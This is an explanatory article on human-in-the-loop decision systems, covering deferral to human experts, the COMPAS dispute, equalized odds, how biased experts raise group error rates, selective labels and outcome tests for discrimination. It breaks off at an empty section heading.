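# When machines defer to biased human experts: error and prejudice in human-in-the-loop decision systems

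## What does it mean for a machine to defer to a human expert?

A human-in-the-loop decision system combines a statistical model with a person who makes some or all of the final decisions. Courts, child-welfare agencies, hospitals and social media companies use these systems, and the human expert may be a judge, a caseworker, a doctor, a content moderator or a crowdworker paid per task. If the expert makes more mistakes about one group than about another, the system can too, even if the model alone treats the groups alike.

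A machine defers to a human expert when it passes a case to the human, whose decision becomes the system's decision. In a bail system, for example, a model might use a defendant's age, charges and record to estimate the chance of a new arrest, which helps determine whether he goes home or waits in jail for his trial. For many defendants the estimate is plainly low or plainly high, but for some it falls in the middle, where the model is wrong nearly as often as it is right. The system can let the model decide these cases anyway or hand them to a judge. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) opened with a bail judge and a risk score, and gave their model a third possible output besides yes and no, called PASS, which leaves the decision to the human. They also recognized that if the judge is very inaccurate about a defendant's group, or biased against it, the uncertain model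 may still make the better decision.

### Deferral, and advice that a human can override

Handing over a case in this way is deferral. The usual motive is volume: in online fraud detection, for example, analysts may have time for only about 5% of purchases. In its simplest form deferral needs just a score and two cut-offs. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a system for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the question is whether a picture contains an animal. Write m(x) for the model's score on picture x, between 0 and 1, and h(x) for the human's answer. The system's answer is

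h(x) if θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂, and the model's own answer otherwise.

A search over pairs of cut-offs finds the most accurate pair that keeps the deferral rate, the share of cases sent to the human, within a set limit. Bondi and colleagues chose a rate of about 1%. The model's predictions were right for 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Other methods divide the work differently. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, looks for regions of the input where the model is trustworthy. Learning to defer trains the model to pass cases to the human based on how well the human is likely to do on them.

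In most courts that use risk scores, the judge sees the score, or a recommendation based on it, and then decides every case, easy or hard. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats this as the normal arrangement in criminal justice. A decision against the recommendation is called an override.

In Kentucky, pretrial officers must check whether each defendant qualifies for release based on risk and charge (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026). Low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors can go home without a judge's decision. Everyone else goes to a judge, who may consider the risk score. This is deferral only in a loose sense, because the rule is not based on how uncertain the model is. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that automatic release of low-level arrestees in Kentucky cut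 total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with a small and statistically insignificant effect on rearrest.

The distinction matters for bias. Under deferral, a prejudiced judge decides only the cases the model hands over, and the model does not influence those decisions. Under advice, the same judge decides every case, and the model's score can sway each decision in either direction.

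Designers of deferral systems often assume that a person who receives a deferred case behaves like a person working alone, but two experiments provide evidence against this. Based on this assumption, the designers collect people's unaided answers and use them to compute how well the human and the model would have done as a team.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 pictures each that the model had deferred. With no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time. When told only that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction did harm. On pictures that the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

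In medicine, the notice of deferral had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each of whom might need any of three treatments. Without AI, the clinicians left out a needed treatment 31% of the time. When the software withheld a prediction and displayed "the model defers to you", they left it out 42% of the time, although they had all first confirmed that a deferral expresses no opinion. Their rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed (40% without AI and 41% with the deferral message). Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that comparison properly. The experiment used online vignettes rather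 than real patients, and because the software showed some predictions for a patient while withholding others, clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a "no". Neither experiment compared outcomes by race or sex, so we cannot assume that any shift towards undertreatment is the same for every group of patients.

The model also differs between the arrangements. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that when a model learns to predict and defer together, nothing in its training keeps it accurate on the cases it will defer. Its scores on those cases are then useless as advice. The human's choice differs too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied expert quiz players who could either let an AI answer for them without seeing its answer first or look at its suggestion and then decide. This is the reverse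 of deferral, since the human hands over to the machine, but they also treat the two choices as distinct. They note that earlier work rarely observed both in the same people.

### Why have a human at all?

The most common reason for a machine to defer to a human expert is that the expert has information the model lacks, which researchers call side information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo as examples, and Madras and colleagues imagine a doctor who can order more tests after the model defers a patient's case. But access to more information can also bias the expert's decision. A judge who can see remorse can also see demeanour, which may predict very little, and can usually see the defendant's race. Leitão and colleagues warn that people are especially prone to prejudice when they have information that correlates with characteristics such as race.

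Another reason to defer to a human is that some cases are unlike the training data. A model's reliability is hardest to judge when the world has changed since its training, as when fraudsters switch methods, whereas people can learn from a handful of new examples. However, a model can give an unfamiliar case a confident score, and the case then never reaches the human, which weakens this argument for deferral.

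Deferring to a human can also make a decision more accountable, because a judge can give reasons and a defendant can argue with them. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes a 2011 state law that directed judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and to explain any demand for cash. But human decision-makers are not automatically accountable. Bao, Zhou and colleagues observe in *It's COMPASlicated* that American judges have almost unchecked discretion and have resisted rules that would make them write down why they departed from a risk score.

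### Error rates and equalized odds

Whether the expert's part in a system is fair depends first on what we count. In the bail examples below, a "positive" is a decision to treat someone as high risk.

- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the decision treats as having it. Of 100 defendants who would stay out of trouble, a court jails 20, and the rate is 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision treats as not having it. Of 50 defendants who would commit a new offence, the court releases 15, and the rate is 30%.
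- A protected attribute is a characteristic by which one compares outcomes, such as the race that a sheriff's office records at booking.
- A group gap is the difference between two groups in some stated rate. If the false positive rate is 25% for men and 20% for women, there is a gap of 5 points in false positive rates.
- Equalized odds holds when both error rates are the same in every group, for instance 20% and 30% for Black and white defendants alike.

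The last of these comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the prediction or decision and A for the protected attribute, the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The case y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal across groups, and the case y = 1 makes the true positive rates, and therefore the false negative rates, equal. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in place of a simpler requirement that the decision rate be the same in each group. A bank could meet the simpler requirement by lending to reliable applicants in one group and unreliable applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. If the groups default at different rates, requiring equal decision rates would also rule out even a perfect prediction.

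### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the later research reuses data from one dispute over these measures. COMPAS is a commercial risk score from Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica journalists matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records, and had usable data on 7,214 people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above 4 as higher risk. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

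| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the two error rates as evidence of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk score meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminal justice researchers, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS itself.

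Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures must conflict when the groups have different base rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its higher-risk members who do, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward data, the recidivism rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Any adjustment to the score that removed this gap would make the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

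*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a popular reading of this result, in which the unequal error rates are an artefact of the base rates and perhaps of little consequence. That reading assumes the recorded base rates are accurate. Bao and colleagues object that the data record rearrest, not reoffending, and that policing varies by place in ways that correlate with race.

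Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica's file had kept 998 reoffenders whom its own two-year cut-off should have excluded. This inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova's 51% and 39% come from the uncorrected file, so both are probably too high. The mistake barely changed the error rates, and it did not change the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. According to Northpointe's response, cited in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the file also lacks several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses. Researchers can compare methods by training new models on these data, but the results are a poor guide to what would happen in a Florida courtroom.

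### Three things called bias

The two sides in 2016 disagreed partly about what "bias" means. It can mean a difference in decision rates (such as the 59% and 35% in the table), a difference in error rates (such as the 45% and 23%), or prejudice, as when a judge holds a defendant's race against him. One can easily occur without another. A judge with no prejudice who follows a score with unequal error rates will pass the inequality on, and a prejudiced judge may detain the same share of each group if the group he dislikes contains fewer risky defendants.

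Most studies measure decisions or errors and infer prejudice from them. The inference is often reasonable, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm it. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different underlying causes, some of which look fair and some not, can produce identical statistics for outcome, decision and protected attribute. In one sentencing study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges who departed from a tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. The reviewers say this may reflect bias against an out-group, but a judge can also depart from the advice because of something in the file that the researchers never saw. Error rates are often partly guesswork too, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels.

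## How does an expert's bias pass into the decisions of the whole system?

An error in a deferral system comes either from the model, on a case it kept, or from the expert, on a case the model passed on. Within any one group, let d be the deferral rate, m the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, and h the expert's error rate on the deferred cases. The group's error rate under the whole system is then

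(1 − d) × m + d × h.

In any deferral system, a group's overall error rate combines the model's errors on the cases it keeps with the expert's errors on the cases deferred to them. Even if the model is equally accurate on the cases it keeps from each group, overall error rates can differ because the model defers one group's cases more often or because the expert makes more errors on that group.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with 1,000 cases each. In both groups, the model errs on 5% of the cases it is confident about and 30% of the cases it is uncertain about. It is uncertain about 20% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's. An expert then takes over the uncertain cases and errs on 15% of those from group A and 28% of those from group B.

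| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | 200 | 400 |
| Model's errors on confident cases | 40 | 30 |
| Model's errors on uncertain cases | 60 | 120 |
| Expert's errors on uncertain cases | 30 | 112 |
| Error rate, model alone | 10% | 15% |
| Error rate, model with expert | 7% | 14.2% |

The expert lowers the error rate for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 5 points to 7.2 because the expert halves the errors on group A's uncertain cases and removes only 8 of the 120 on group B's. An expert who erred on 15% of the uncertain cases in both groups would lower group B's overall error rate to 9%, and the remaining gap of 2 points would come entirely from group B's larger share of uncertain cases. If the expert erred on 15% of group A's uncertain cases and 22.5% of group B's, the gap would stay at 5 points. If the expert erred on more than 30% of group B's uncertain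 cases, group B would do worse than with no expert.

In this example, a designer who capped group B's deferral rate at 20% because the system defers the group twice as often would raise the group's error rate to 14.6%. The model would decide 200 more of the group's uncertain cases, and it errs on 30% of them where the expert errs on 28%. Madras and colleagues suggest that a less biased model should probably defer less often for a group against which the expert is biased. That advice lowers the group's errors only if the bias is large enough to make the expert worse than the model.

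The same sum gives the false positive rate if one counts only people without the outcome, and the false negative rate if one counts only people with it. Both rates are worth calculating, because an expert who wrongly detains 28% of one group affects people very differently from one who wrongly releases 28% of it.

### Unequal deferral rates

A single confidence cut-off can send one group's cases to human review more often than another's, even when the system doesn't use group membership. If a lender has made few loans to some group, or its members have thin credit files, the model's estimates for them tend to fall nearer the middle of the scale. More of them then land in the uncertain range and go to a loan officer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for consumer credit, and a similar one for predictions of reoffending, where the training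 data may contain too few women and people from racial minorities. The deferred loan applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a uniform cut-off could therefore amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Their case studies are hypothetical, so they explain how a disparity could arise but don't measure one.

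Early evidence on abstention concerned the cases the model keeps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets of images and text and let each model abstain when its confidence fell below a cut-off. They grouped cases by both the correct answer and a misleading cue, so that waterbirds photographed over land formed one group. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell.

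Abstention removes only the errors a model makes when it is unsure. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about an untreated patient who has the fluid but no tube. The model keeps her case, and the doctor who might have caught the mistake never sees it. In the worked example, the model's error rate on confident cases was 5% in both groups, but Jones and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the rates will usually be equal. They also found that models trained to do well on the group where they perform worst largely avoided the problem, though such training requires knowing each example's group. They did not study what happens to the deferred cases, and they left open whether it is fair to defer cases from some groups more often than others.

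Later work found the same widening among demographic groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) let a model that predicts high or low income abstain on about a fifth of cases, which raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. The share of high earners it misclassified as low earners fell only for white men and rose for other groups. This error rate was then 40 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, a wider gap than when the model decided every case. Error gaps by race also widened in a dataset of Wisconsin criminal cases. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, also found that abstention cut the overall error rate but did not even out results between groups. On five of its six fairness measures, the best method was one that never abstained.

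Measurements of deferral rates are more mixed. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set a confidence cut-off meant to have three image models answer for about 80% of bird pictures. The models answered for the worst-served group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than for pictures overall. A different confidence score, calculated from the same models, cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same switch raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points and barely reduced the shortfall in one of the three models. Sahoo and colleagues also proved that groups have equal deferral rates at every possible cut-off only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. This condition is demanding, so a designer may have to settle for equal rates at one cut-off. The groups were combinations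 of bird type and background in the bird pictures and kinds of setting in the second dataset, not groups of people.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) provides a counterexample from education. Its models, which predict how pupils will do on mathematics questions, deferred between 19% and 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rates varied more by age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this to older pupils facing harder questions, which is plausible. If so, a higher deferral rate can simply mean harder cases. But a check by gender or age can miss a problem in a smaller group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most, while most fairness checks cover only broad ones.

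In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) give a method for choosing each group's abstention rate directly, but they leave out the expert's bias by assuming that whoever takes the remaining cases will treat them accurately and fairly. More broadly, researchers have largely studied fairness and human–AI cooperation separately, as Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) observe in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*. A study that covers only the cases the model decides can report equal deferral rates and still miss most of the errors. For group B in the worked example, the expert makes 112 of the system's 142 mistakes.

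### One-sided overrides

When the human sees the score on every case, bias can enter through the direction of the overrides. Suppose 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released, and a risk score recommends detaining 20 of them in each group. In group A, the judge releases 5 of those 20 and detains 4 of the 80 whom the score would release. In group B, he releases 1 and detains 8. The judge has overridden the score nine times in each group, but the false positive rate is now 19% for group A and 27% for group B. An audit that compared only override rates would not detect this difference.

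Some decision systems show a prediction with a warning flag when the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues consider the most troubling override in such systems to be one that turns a favourable but uncertain prediction into a refusal or a strict sentence. The flag is meant to make people think harder, but a prejudiced lender or judge can also use it as a respectable reason to discount a favourable prediction. If predictions about one group are uncertain more often, they will be flagged more often.

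In practice, human overrides have both widened and narrowed disparities between groups. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that Kentucky judges replaced a lenient default with harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that human oversight narrowed gaps in investigation rates compared with the algorithm acting alone. In the sentencing study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, race, age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice.

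The error identity needs a small change to cover advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) replace the deferral rate with a weight between 0 and 1 for how far the final decision follows the human's own judgement. In their invented example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and see two equally common types of patient. Working alone, the doctors are off by 1 grade on the first type and 0.5 on the second, and the model is off by 0.35 and 0.65. If the doctors put a weight of 0.9 on their own judgement for the first type and 0.1 for the second, the errors are 0.94 and 0.64, which is worse on average than either the doctors or the model alone. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the errors are 0.51 and 0.54. The doctors' unaided skill and the model are the same in both cases. The gap between the two types of patient nearly vanishes because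 the doctors rely less on their own judgement for the first type and more for the second.

Donahue and colleagues also proved that if the combined system has a lower average error than both the human and the model, then at least one type of case does no better than it did with the human alone. This holds as long as the combined error on each type of case lies between the human's and the model's. The system can then beat the model on average only if the human is better than the model on some type of case, and on that type, adding the model's judgement cannot reduce the error. In another of their examples, the average error falls to 0.45 grades, from 0.75 for the doctors and 0.5 for the model, but the error for patients whom the doctors had judged well rises from 0.35 to 0.46. These types of case need not correspond to race or sex. Where they do, a system that improves on both the human and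 the model will leave some group no better off than with the human alone, and perhaps worse off.

### Labels from biased reviewers

Many fields have no independent record of the right answer, so developers train the model on past human decisions. Suppose that moderators wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts by one group and 10% of harmless posts by another, perhaps because they mistake a dialect for hostility. A model that reproduced their labels perfectly would make the same mistakes, and a test against those labels would find no errors. The expert's bias then affects both the cases the model decides and the cases it defers. Deferral no longer provides a second opinion, because the model's answer imitates the expert's.

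Biased labels can also distort which cases the system defers to the expert. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires correct answers that are independent of the humans in the system. If the expert's own decisions serve as the correct answers, the expert's measured error is zero for every group. Training will then favour deferral wherever the model disagrees with the expert, even when the model is right.

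The problem can grow when the model is retrained on the expert's decisions. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts review the purchases about which the model is least confident, so their decisions are far from a random sample. In the worked example, the expert would send back 600 new labels, 400 of them for group B. Of the 600, 112 would be wrong labels for group B and 30 would be wrong labels for group A. If the wrong labels mostly said "high risk", the retrained model could learn to rate group B's uncertain cases as high risk, and might become confident enough to stop deferring them. The deferral rate would then fall and the model's agreement with the expert would rise, which would look like progress to anyone monitoring the system.

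People may also pick up bias from the model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems tended to amplify human biases, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people. Professional reviewers with a caseload may react differently from participants in an experiment. But if they react similarly, the expert's error on a group could rise after the system goes into use, even on cases where the model offers no advice.

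### Human accuracy that changes with the mix of cases

In calculations like the one for groups A and B, the expert's error rate is fixed. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested whether that rate stays fixed when the deferral rule changes the mix of cases a person sees.

Pesenti and colleagues first ran three deferral methods on four datasets with human annotations: chest X-rays, galaxies, tweets that might contain hate speech, and photographs of ten kinds of everyday object and animal. Selective prediction defers when the model's highest predicted probability is low. Compare Confidence trains a second model to predict human error and weighs that prediction against the classifier's confidence. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

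The chest X-rays were imbalanced from the start, with only 3.21% of the training images showing a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on few examples of a class is less certain about it, and in a hospital it may even be welcome. For the other three datasets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class progressively rarer in the training data, retrained the models, and again deferred about 10% of cases. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases at the start and end of this process.

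| Dataset | Selective prediction | Compare Confidence | Realizable Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Tweets | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
| Objects and animals | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A class that is rare in training can therefore make up nearly everything the human sees, but it does not always. If collapsed lungs were as rare among the test X-rays as in training, they would make up only about 12% to 16% of the images deferred to the doctor.

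In the human half of the study, 226 online participants each classified 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". The researchers took the images from those that Realizable Surrogate had deferred, leaving out poor or ambiguous ones. One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, and a third saw the reverse. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, so the images in the unbalanced sets were no harder. Participants received no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right.

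Participants did worse on whichever type of galaxy was common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced set, 62% when most of the images were smooth, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare, though the last figure was not significantly different from the balanced set. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies was 86% when they were rare and about 65% (calculated from the published averages) when they were common. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced set and 65% or 66% in the unbalanced sets. The mix had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for the type of galaxy, so the loss was limited to the common type. Accuracy was also steady throughout the task, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

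Research on visual search would predict the opposite, since airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved more like students in a multiple-choice exam who, after answering "B" five times in a row, begin to doubt it and change a correct answer. In the lopsided sets, the longer a participant had given the same answer, the more likely their next switch to a different answer was to be wrong. The balanced set showed no such pattern. Pesenti and colleagues do not regard this exploratory analysis as conclusive.

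The classes in the experiment were types of galaxy, not social groups, so applying the result to prejudice is an inference. For example, a model may have seen few low-risk defendants from group B, be unsure about them, and defer them in large numbers. The judge would then receive a run of group B defendants who are nearly all low-risk, expect a more even mix, and start to judge some of them dangerous. Group B's false positive rate would rise, although the judge began with no bias against the group. A judge who already held a stereotype about group B would expect an even larger share of dangerous defendants, and the effect could be stronger. The effect could also be weaker in court, because judges have years of experience with the mix of people who come before them, while the participants had only written instructions, twelve example images and four practice trials, with no feedback. Pesenti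 and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, which might remove some of the effect, but they did not test it.

If the effect does carry over, a designer cannot assume that an expert's error on a random sample of cases will hold for the deferred ones. In the worked example, a rise of only three points in the expert's error on group B, from 28% to 31%, would leave that group worse off than if the model had decided every case.

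## How can biased judgment be told apart from better information?

Suppose a risk score recommends release for 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B, and a judge detains 10 from group A and 20 from group B. The judge may be prejudiced against group B, or the files may contain information the score doesn't use, such as a threat to a witness, that is more common in group B's cases. Either explanation could produce override rates of 10% and 20%, so the rates alone can't distinguish prejudice from better information.

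Judges may also override a score for other reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out that a judge may weigh the recorded facts differently from the score, or may want to detain more people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that a judge may respond to noise, meaning noticeable cues that predict little, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Most judges probably act on a mixture of these reasons. To find out whether the overrides in each group improve decisions, a researcher has to know what would have happened without them.

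### Selective labels

A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gives this problem its name. In the example above, suppose 12 of the 80 group B defendants whom the judge released reoffend, a rate of 15%. The court's records would be the same whether or not the 20 detained defendants were riskier. If they were no riskier, only 3 of them would have reoffended, and 17 of the detentions were needless. If the judge made good use of side information, perhaps 12 of the 20 would have reoffended.

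Outcomes are missing only when the human made the harsher decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to check which was right. When the officer refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Similarly, an auditor can check a judge's lenient overrides against later arrests but cannot check the harsh ones, which matter most if the worry is prejudice.

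In child welfare, an agency may learn how a case turned out only if a worker screened it in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this by hiding the outcomes of screened-out cases from the training data. Performance fell for every method except one that only predicted the human's decision, and it fell especially far for the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

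One common method is to estimate the missing outcomes of detained people from released people with the same recorded facts. This assumes that, within such a group, those the judge detained were no riskier than those he released. The method therefore can't detect whether the judge had useful information that isn't in the record, because it assumes he did not. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded factors of this kind makes evaluations misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when the judge sees more than the algorithm, and a single figure only under stronger assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also points out that if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant,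 no one of that kind has a recorded outcome, which leaves nobody to compare with.

The range of possible results can be too wide to be useful without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that all of them would have behaved well, then that all would have behaved badly. They found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

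### Biased outcome measures

A complete set of outcomes can still mislead if the measure is biased. Suppose 30 of every 100 released defendants in both group A and group B commit a new offence, but police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily and catch 24 of the 30, compared with 15 in group A. The records will show a reoffending rate of 24% for group B and 15% for group A. A judge who detains more of group B out of prejudice will seem well informed, and a model trained on the same arrests will also predict a higher risk for group B.

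Foster-care placement could mislead in a similar way, because officials also decide it. If caseworkers remove children from one group's homes at a lower level of danger, screeners who investigate more of that group's families will see more placements and may take them as proof of their own good judgement.

These examples are hypothetical, and the records alone cannot show how large such a bias is. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses, where observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the outcome with another measure of the same thing, or examining a sample of records closely. In bail cases, missed court dates are a useful second measure because they don't depend on where police patrol. The designs below can address missing outcomes, but they don't correct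 biased ones.

### The outcome test and inframarginality

The simplest test for discrimination compares decision rates between groups, but those rates can differ because of a real difference in risk rather than prejudice. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of the decisions instead, which is called the outcome test. If borrowers from a minority repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably required stronger applications from them. If police searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers have probably searched Black drivers on weaker evidence.

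Prejudice affects the standard for borderline cases, but the outcome test compares averages over everyone who met the standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests bias against Black drivers. The difference comes entirely from people well above the threshold, which is why economists call this problem inframarginality.

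Adding a comparison of decision rates does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two scenarios that produce identical search statistics for a "red" and a "blue" group of drivers.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold, scenario 1 | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold, scenario 2 | 30% | 25% |

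Both tests point to discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 blue drivers face the lower threshold. Risk varies much more among blue drivers there, so officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent among them. The same thing can happen with a judge who knows more about one group. He can sort that group's defendants more accurately, so his average results for the two groups will differ even if he holds both to the same standard.

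Simoiu and colleagues' own solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. It requires assumptions about the shape of those distributions, and in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) object that its results are sensitive to them. They propose reporting discrimination only when both simple tests agree, which for loans means that a group gets fewer loans and repays them more often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the share of applicants who belong to that group moves in only one direction as the estimated chance of repayment rises. This roughly requires that lenders find it equally hard to judge risk in each group, so the guarantee does not cover scenario 2.

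The condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, police stops and law school admissions, though the test is often inconclusive when the groups' average risks differ greatly. Poor information about a group can also be part of the discrimination. Gaebler and Goel note that when one group's risk is harder to judge, the decision-maker may be deliberately ignoring useful facts, as American lenders did when they refused loans to minority applicants and disregarded signs of individual creditworthiness.

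### Quasi-random assignment of cases

Many courts assign judges by rota, so the judge who hears a case depends on when the defendant arrives. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants on average, so researchers can use one judge's releases to learn about defendants another judge would have detained.

Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 white defendants, of whom 10 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 13 reoffend. The lenient judge's 10 extra releases led to 3 more reoffenders, so white defendants at the margin have a 30% risk of reoffending. If the same calculation gives 15% for Black defendants, the judges are detaining Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants. *Racial bias in bail decisions* applies the outcome test at the margin in this way, which avoids the inframarginality problem.

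The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Angelova and colleagues object that this effectively requires judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct. The calculation also assumes that judges affect reoffending only through the decision to release. It cannot distinguish hostility from a sincere but false stereotype, since both lower the bar for detention. A judge who used race as an accurate guide to risk would pass the test, although the law may forbid using race this way.

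Angelova and colleagues instead use the rota to estimate the missing outcomes. If judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of low-scoring defendants, and 14%, 16% and 18% of those released misbehave, a straight line through these points implies that 20% would misbehave if all were released. By repeating this at different score cut-offs, they compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Holding the release rate equal removes the effect of leniency, so any remaining difference comes from how the judge ranks defendants by risk. The method assumes that the extrapolation is accurate and that judges care only about misconduct. It measures whether a judge's discretion helps, but a poor result could come from prejudice or noise.

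### Cut-offs in a recommendation rule

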